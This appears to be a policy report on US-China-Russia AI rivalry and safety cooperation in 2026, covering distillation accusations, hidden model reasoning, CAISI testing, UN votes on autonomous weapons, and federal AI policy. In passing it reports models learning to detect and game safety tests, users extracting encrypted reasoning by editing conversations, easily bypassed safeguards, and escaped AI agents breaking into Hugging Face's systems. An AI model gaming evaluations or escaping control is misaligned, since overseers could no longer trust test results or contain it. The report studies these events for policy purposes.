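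In July the dispute spread to the two governments. The White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

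China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but added that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement and called it Beijing's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot. The ministry had a point that the practice is common. Asia Times reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, whose design is based largely on DeepSeek-V3. But those Chinese models have open weights, so the company did not need fraudulent accounts.

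American laboratories have responded by hiding more of what their models do. Claude reasons in writing before it answers, and developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface receive this reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. The interface now checks for such edits and returns an error if it finds any. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created since 31 August 2026, then to every account using its newest models.

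A model's reasoning can be useful evidence about its safety. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. A tester who could not read the reasoning would miss that, and might take good behaviour in the test as a sign of good behaviour in use. Anthropic can still show Claude's reasoning to evaluators it trusts, but these are unlikely to include Chinese researchers because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

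One measure against copying may have interfered with safety testing. According to Goargula AI News (2026), Anthropic apologised in June for a hidden safeguard that made Claude Fable 5's answers worse whenever the system flagged possible distillation. Researchers objected that this could corrupt evaluations, because testers could not know they were measuring a weakened model. American testers faced the same problem as Chinese ones. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an older model and tells the user.

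Rivalry between countries explains only part of this secrecy. An American company would also want to stop other American companies from copying its product. Anthropic gives a safety reason too, that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. If so, hiding the reasoning reduces one shared risk but makes it harder for outsiders to study other risks. The policy also seems to be working, so a reversal is unlikely. The Business Times reports that Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved.

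The same disputes with Chinese competitors have led rival American companies to share more information with each other. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee recommended that the country share more threat information.

### What still reaches the other side

A good deal of safety information passes between the United States and China through publication. The table shows the clearest examples, most of which involved no agreement between the two sides.

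| Date | What became available | Did both sides take part? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab's tests of 18 models for extreme risks | No |
| Since September 2025 | CAISI reports on at least six Chinese releases | No |
| 2026 | Singapore Consensus on safety research | Yes |
| July 2026 | A Chinese open model that helped contain escaped American agents | No |
| August 2026 | Z.ai's safety reasons for delaying the weights of GLM-5.3 | No |

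CAISI's reports began in September 2025 with several DeepSeek models, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In 2026 CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Competition is one reason for these reports. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI must also assess "the state of international AI competition".

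Chinese developers can learn from British and American government tests how dangerous their models are and how far they lag behind the most capable ones. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. But CAISI has an interest in publicising the weaknesses of Chinese models, and Chinese readers may treat its findings as advertising for American ones.

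CAISI also publishes advice unrelated to China. NIST's list of CAISI's recent work includes practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what its users can do. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Anyone in China can read both, so rivalry has not stopped the US government from publishing this kind of safety information.

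Chinese laboratories have become somewhat more open about risk. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it initially withheld the weights, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the model's safeguards proved easy to bypass.

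Xiao recounts that after OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain them. Nobody needed Beijing's permission to use it. The help resulted from Chinese openness rather than an act of cooperation, and such help would end if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights or Washington stopped Americans from using them.

Direct contact between scientists seems to be declining. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and recommends meeting online or in third countries as safer options. Unofficial meetings continue, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Xiao gives no figures and works at a centre that promotes such contact, but has less reason than most to exaggerate its decline.

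Published work shows only part of the exchange between laboratories. An engineer at one company could privately warn an acquaintance at another without leaving a public record. The number of publications can also rise without either side becoming more open, because CAISI has more to test when Chinese companies release more models.

### Who belongs to which organisation

Government institutes regularly exchange test methods with each other, but not with China. Their international network began in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions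 in AI measurement* (2026). This is level 3 cooperation, and non-members also have access to the guidance.

Even these partners withhold some information. Canada's institute argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding details such as test data on biological weapons and information about jailbreaks. It said criminals could misuse these details and test questions could end up in a model's training data. Both reasons would apply to exchanges with China even if countries were not competing over AI.

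China introduced its own counterpart at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay by someone who attended the closed meeting, calls it the AI Safety and Development Institute and describes it as a network of Chinese safety organisations. China had not yet presented such a body when the international network began in 2024, which may partly explain why it was not a founding member, but that reason has been weaker since Paris. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the international network dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025. The change moved it away, at least in name, from the subject on which it might have most in common with China.

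Each country now also has an organisation that the other can see as hostile. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on the supply chain for chips and AI. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica. Chinese suspicion of American groupings is harder to document, but the People's Daily's warning in June against an "AI Iron Curtain" suggests that Beijing sees a risk of being shut out. Pax Silica deals mainly with supplies, so it would not be a natural place to exchange safety tests. The danger is that countries come to treat joining any AI organisation, including one for safety, as choosing between the two powers.

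### Were controls followed by less contact?

If controls drive the two governments apart, official contact on AI should drop after each new control. The table lists the main American measures and the next official meeting or joint statement on AI after each.

| American measure | Next official contact on AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first broad chip controls | Bletchley Declaration, 13 months later |
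| 17 November 2023: licences for chips going to Chinese companies abroad | Geneva talks, six months later |
| January 2025: a worldwide system of chip licences, abandoned in May | Beijing summit, 16 months later |
| April 2025: ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Beijing summit, 13 months later |
| 15 January 2026: looser rules for some chips | Beijing summit, four months later |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on foreign subsidiaries | New York talks, under four months later |
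| 22 July 2026: accusation against Moonshot | New York talks, two months later |
| 19 October 2026: sanctions on five Chinese companies | Shenzhen meeting, one month later |
| 16 November 2026: rule on renting chips | Shenzhen meeting, three days later |

In the first half of the table, the longest gap in talks included both measures of 2025, and talks resumed after the rules had loosened. This seems to support the idea that controls reduce contact, but the gap began in May 2024, months before those measures, and also included a change of president and a trade war.

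In October the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese start-up founded by a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, and on four companies linked to it, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The United States also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested against both measures and, in the same statement, asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

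The clearest counterexample came on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and talked about AI even though the rule on renting chips took effect that day. Two days earlier, Beijing had said that the rule departed from what the leaders had agreed and had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose head also leads the American side in the AI talks, had written the rule.

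However, Washington seems to have held back some measures to protect its relationship with China. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that a committee of US agencies had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the year before, but that the government had never added it. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* attributes this to a wish to avoid raising tensions. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump said his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

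If Washington shelves the harshest measures, the table understates how harmful controls could be. These cases also show that good relations can restrain controls, just as controls can harm relations. Summits are a crude measure of contact, because presidents may keep meeting while their officials and scientists become more cautious. The working-level exchange due in November may not have happened.

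### Do controls spoil talks or make them worth having?

Critics say the controls destroy the trust that safety cooperation depends on. The Cairo Review essay argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards international safety rules, and that no such rules could work without China. The events of autumn 2026 count against the critics' view, because the two governments agreed on an incident channel despite the September accusations. They fit better with Xiao's narrower objection to new restrictions just before a meeting, since the meetings took place but produced little technical exchange, though that could have other causes.

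Supporters of the controls think they give Beijing a reason to negotiate. The Cairo Review essay quotes one of them, who hoped to isolate America's adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Chinese officials raised export controls at the Geneva talks and have protested against each new rule, which is some evidence that China would value relief.

But controls work as leverage only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for something, and so far it has not asked for safety cooperation. When it loosened the rules in January 2026, its conditions included enough chips for American buyers, independent testing of the chips in the United States and checks on who would use them. China got easier access to the H200 without promising to test a model, report an incident or share a safeguard. Many American supporters of talks also want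 to keep export controls off the agenda, which protects the controls from bargaining but means Beijing cannot earn relief through better safety work.

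## Russia's part in the competition and in AI diplomacy

Russia is a minor competitor in frontier AI, but it uses simpler AI in its war in Ukraine and has a say in the international bodies that write rules for weapons. Western chip controls are stricter for Russia than for China. The United States and its allies imposed the controls on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, not as part of an AI race.

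### What Russia has and lacks

Two companies lead Russian AI. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat, and Yandex, best known for its search engine, makes the assistant Alice. Both serve mainly Russian speakers. Other Russian developers build on Chinese work. In 2025, for example, T-Bank based its T-Pro 2.0 model on Qwen3, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published. This gives Russia some benefit from Chinese research without any agreement between the two governments.

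The main constraint on Russia's AI development is access to chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and Russian buyers have since depended on resellers in other countries, who charge more and cannot easily supply enough chips for a frontier training run. Russia is also short of money. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Russia's economy was barely a tenth the size of China's and that sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West.

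Russia has also lost skilled people and part of what had been its strongest technology company, Yandex. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a cloud company, Nebius, which has since agreed to supply AI computing power to the American companies Microsoft and Meta.

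President Vladimir Putin, by contrast, claimed in November 2026 that Russia had a global advantage in AI, as the state outlet RT (2026) reported. According to Sputnik (2026), a state news agency, he meant Russia's energy supply, which includes huge oil and gas reserves, hydropower and renewable sources. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, so this supply would attract a developer that already had chips, but it does little for one that can't get them.

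Military AI needs far less computing power. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself. The agency said it ran on a small Nvidia computer mounted on a Chinese-made board. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia can get around sanctions, but even if its account is wrong, a drone like this needs only a small computer. Companies put the same kind of module into ordinary robots, so controls that keep Russia from getting enough chips for a data centre won't keep it from equipping drones. Nearly five years of full-scale war have also let Russian forces try out such weapons in battle, which Chinese forces have not been able to do.

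### Outside Bletchley, active at the United Nations

Russia did not take part in the 2023 Bletchley summit and does not belong to the international network of government testing institutes. The war in Ukraine explains its absence better than AI competition does, since Britain invited China, a much stronger competitor, to Bletchley. The war would have kept Russia out of most Western-led meetings on any subject.

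Russia has looked for partners elsewhere. At the start of 2025, Putin instructed his government and Sber to work with China on AI. That July, the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, called for the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI. Russia has a reason to prefer the UN, because its influence there does not depend on how good its AI models are.

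In November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to the legal news agency RAPSI (2026). It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

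Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, presented the vote as a defeat for the West. He said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future "without the diktat of a number of countries and corporations", as the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported. Russia stresses that no select group of states or companies should monopolise AI and that developing countries need better access to it. This complaint is about who controls the technology and has little to do with the dangers that dominate US-China talks, such as cyberattacks by escaped agents.

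The United States and the European Union both objected to the draft. Washington opposes a UN role in governing AI, whoever proposes it. The EU has an extensive AI law of its own, so a general dislike of rules can't explain its objection. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. China, like Russia, prefers the UN as the place for AI rules, but it did not co-sponsor the draft.

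The draft leaves out military AI, the area where Russia matters most. This is partly because the committee that approved the draft deals with economic questions, while another handles disarmament. Russia has mostly been on the opposing side in disarmament votes.

### How the three states voted on military AI

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The UN General Assembly first passed a resolution on such weapons in 2023, and in 2025 it first voted on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The table gives the votes of the full Assembly. "Not against" means a state voted for the text, abstained or did not vote.

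| Subject and year | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Not against | Not against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Not against | Against |
| Military AI in general, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | For, or did not vote | Against |

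The 2024 total comes from Human Rights Watch (2024) and the later ones from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons in what appears to be the committee vote of autumn 2026. Overall support has therefore barely changed, although the totals don't show whether the United States, China or Russia changed its vote.

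Russia's position has been the most consistent. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution that set up a new UN forum to discuss autonomous weapons. Russia has argued for years that existing international law covers these weapons and that any discussion belongs with a group of experts in Geneva. China has said at the Geneva talks that it could accept a ban on a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched. Such a ban would leave China free to develop most other autonomous weapons, and it kept this option open by abstaining in 2025.

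The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution but voted against its successor a year later. The change of president is probably the main reason, because the Trump administration also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal exchanges of views in Geneva (level 1 on this report's scale of cooperation). Another reason may be that the 2025 text asked states to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

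The strangest of the four votes was on a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France, even though those three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against. The change of US president therefore can't fully explain the result. The resolution covers entire command systems, not just the decision to launch, and it describes human control as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear states dislike seeing in texts they haven't written.

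Competitive pressure could explain why the United States and Russia voted the same way on every 2025 text in the table. Each may fear that a rival would ignore limits that it followed itself. But China faces the same pressure and voted against none of the texts. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a country can vote for one without having to follow it, and China may have seen a chance to look more responsible than the United States.

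### Delay in Geneva

The talks that could produce binding rules on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up the rest, and Russia has this power no matter how far behind it is in frontier AI.

In September 2026, after talks led by the Netherlands, 128 countries agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. A conference in November had to decide what to do next. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up business at the start in a dispute over observers' rights. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate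 AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still stalling on 20 November, close to the deadline.

The conference eventually agreed to hold further talks aimed at producing rules by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and adds that the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. So American opposition mattered, but Russia caused the delays over procedure.

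Russia drafts resolutions on civilian AI, where it has little to give up, and obstructs progress on limiting weapons that it is using in a war. This fits the idea that competition makes states resist restraint, but the war seems to matter more than any race to build AI. A country fighting with drones would have reason to resist limits on them even if nobody were competing to build frontier models.

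### The three-way summit in Shenzhen

During the same week, Putin attended the APEC summit in China, where he offered to share Russian expertise in AI with other members, RT reported. Alongside that summit, he met Xi and Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit between the leaders of the three countries.

The official text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points:

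1. The three countries committed to reforming the UN.
2. They plan to increase the supply of refined fuel.
3. They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The declaration does not mention AI, but Putin told reporters afterwards that the leaders had discussed the opportunities and threats it creates, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). According to a Chinese account, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026), Putin said Russia was ready to work with China and the United States on international AI governance. In his reported remark on AI, Trump mentioned only Xi, saying the two of them had agreed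 that guardrails were a good thing.

A week later Putin told an AI conference that international cooperation on using AI, including for social purposes, had been a focus of the APEC summit, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). His remark suggests no new commitment on safety.

The declaration may have left out AI for several reasons. Washington already had a separate arrangement with Beijing and may have seen no need to add Russia. The Trump administration also dislikes anything resembling global governance of AI. Or the leaders may have kept to subjects they could agree on quickly. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, says the meeting lasted about 90 minutes and notes that the declaration does not mention Ukraine either, although both Putin and Trump raised it. Since the declaration omits even a subject as large as Ukraine, its omission of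 AI is weak evidence that the leaders disagreed about AI.

The nuclear dialogue is the part of the declaration most relevant to AI risk, but Croucher notes that it has no date, venue or agenda. The need for it has grown because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and China now has more than 600 warheads. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Still, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, so officials may have a chance to add AI to the agenda.

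### Whether two states are enough

An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI development would cover nearly everything that matters today. Russia has so little computing power that inspectors would find few large clusters of chips there. Including Russia would also bring the war in Ukraine and the sanctions into the talks. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. Russia could make the same argument against AI limits that would keep it permanently behind.

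This reasoning does not hold for nuclear command. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons does not bind Russia, which together with the United States holds most of the world's warheads. Moscow may be reluctant to accept similar wording because it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But Washington and Moscow could build on their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which makes no exception for incidents that involve AI.

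The gap is wider for incidents that don't involve nuclear weapons or missile warning systems. If an American company's AI agent escaped and got into a Russian military network, the US-China incident channel would not help, and the 1971 agreement would require a notice only if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war, for example by interfering with missile warning systems. A government at war would be quick to see the intrusion as an attack. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could carry a message about the intrusion if both governments agreed to use them that way.

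Open models seem to add little to the case for including Russia. Anyone there can download the Chinese model that broke into Firefox, but so can people in every other country, and a Russian promise not to misuse such a model would be almost impossible to check. The decisions that could reduce the danger of misuse, about which weights to publish and with what safeguards, are mainly up to Chinese and American developers.

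Russia could become a serious competitor without warning by stealing the weights of a frontier AI system. A state that could never build such a system might still have enough chips to run one. In the theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard most likely to gamble is a hostile one that has become capable before learning how to use the technology safely. A Russia with stolen weights would fit that description closely. Better security at American and Chinese laboratories would reduce the risk of theft without Moscow's consent. After a theft, however, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover every state with a frontier system.

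## What happened to US federal AI safety work after January 2025

The AI safety information that the US government can share with China, Russia or US allies depends on what American companies tell it and which agencies test their models. Both changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Federal policy is easier to follow than diplomacy because executive orders are public and specify what they end and often why, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

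### The reports that companies no longer owe

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the largest models to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and what red-team tests had found. At first, the test results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

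The duties applied to training runs of at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. With those reports, the US government would have learned something about Chinese developers as well as American ones.

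The order did not specifically require companies to report incidents. If a company's agent escaped during a test, the company would have had to report it only if the escape counted as a test result. The reports also went only to the US government, which had no arrangement to share them with China. When these requirements ended, the government lost a source of information that it could have used in a future exchange with China.

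Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, alongside others on racial equity, border policy and Arctic drilling. The opening paragraph criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but gives no reason for revoking the AI order. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* calls the 78 rescissions the most extensive set ever issued in one order.

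A second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of "global AI dominance". It also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Work that passed the review could continue. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in November 2023, remained open.

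### Paris, a new name and the Action Plan

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and dozens of other countries signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned against heavy regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain gave different reasons, including that the statement did not address national security enough. The statement did not require anyone to share safety information, so little was lost by the refusal to sign.

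American policy on such meetings has been steady since. At the New Delhi summit a year later, Kratsios spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration was closer to the US position than the Bletchley Declaration had been. MeriTalk notes that it stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the earlier declaration had concentrated on safety.

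In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI was meant to support American innovation and check that commercial systems met national security standards. Its scope narrowed somewhat, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had continued testing models despite expectations that it would shift from safety to accelerating AI development.

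The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much longer than the January orders, discussed China more, and restored more safety work. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 federal actions, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of the plan is about building faster, but it also backed research into how models work and how to control them. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks.

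### A testing agency with little money and no permanent head

CAISI expanded its work in May 2026 by signing testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and had renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Most of the leading American developers had then agreed to government testing, though no law required it.

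CAISI has had less success inside the government. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

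CAISI is also short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer counts another $5 million a year from a federal loan and reports that the British body has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law.

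In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has published assessments of three Chinese models since the pause began, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In practice, the pause seems to have applied to American models. The administration may want to publicise the weaknesses of a rival's models and not those of American ones. The difference may also arise because CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers, while anyone can test a model with open weights and publish the result.

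Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, he argued that publication helps America compete, partly because CAISI had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products in its reports on DeepSeek. Rivalry with China can therefore be used to argue for openness, even though it might also justify secrecy.

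By October the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Some critics fear politics could now shape the centre's findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Some open work continues. In October, through a partnership with the centre, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

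### What came back in 2026

In late May, Trump was ready to sign a new AI order and had invited executives to watch, but the White House abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical. The order concentrates on hacking and came two months after Mythos appeared.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates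 a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a licensing requirement.

Officials settled the details of the voluntary tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins, but did not publish the details (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), but the text was still secret the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research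 centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the NSA's work.

The Accord came next, on 29 September. Its signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

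1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

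The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though its text acknowledges that laws might follow. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

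The administration has also intervened forcefully to control access to AI models. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which went offline, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the administration blocked it, but the results had little influence. The decision to block it resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, including Bessent and Sacks.

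### The argument over slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort would achieve little without Chinese developers, so the letter in effect treats China as a country to win over.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the White House, he argued for safety in terms of the race, saying "we can win safely" (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky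 training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A wait of that length is slightly shorter than the smallest recent estimate of China's lag, the 93 days that Raschka measured for open-weight models. By that measure, the United States could wait once without losing its lead. Several waits in a row would eliminate the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls held them back.

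Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. The charge is about competition between American companies, and its merit doesn't depend on China's AI industry.

### The case for a voluntary system

The first section of the June order argues for light regulation. It says that America leads because it refuses to "stifle" its industry, and that rapidly deploying the best and most secure technology will help the country meet threats. This argument is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks, where defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do.

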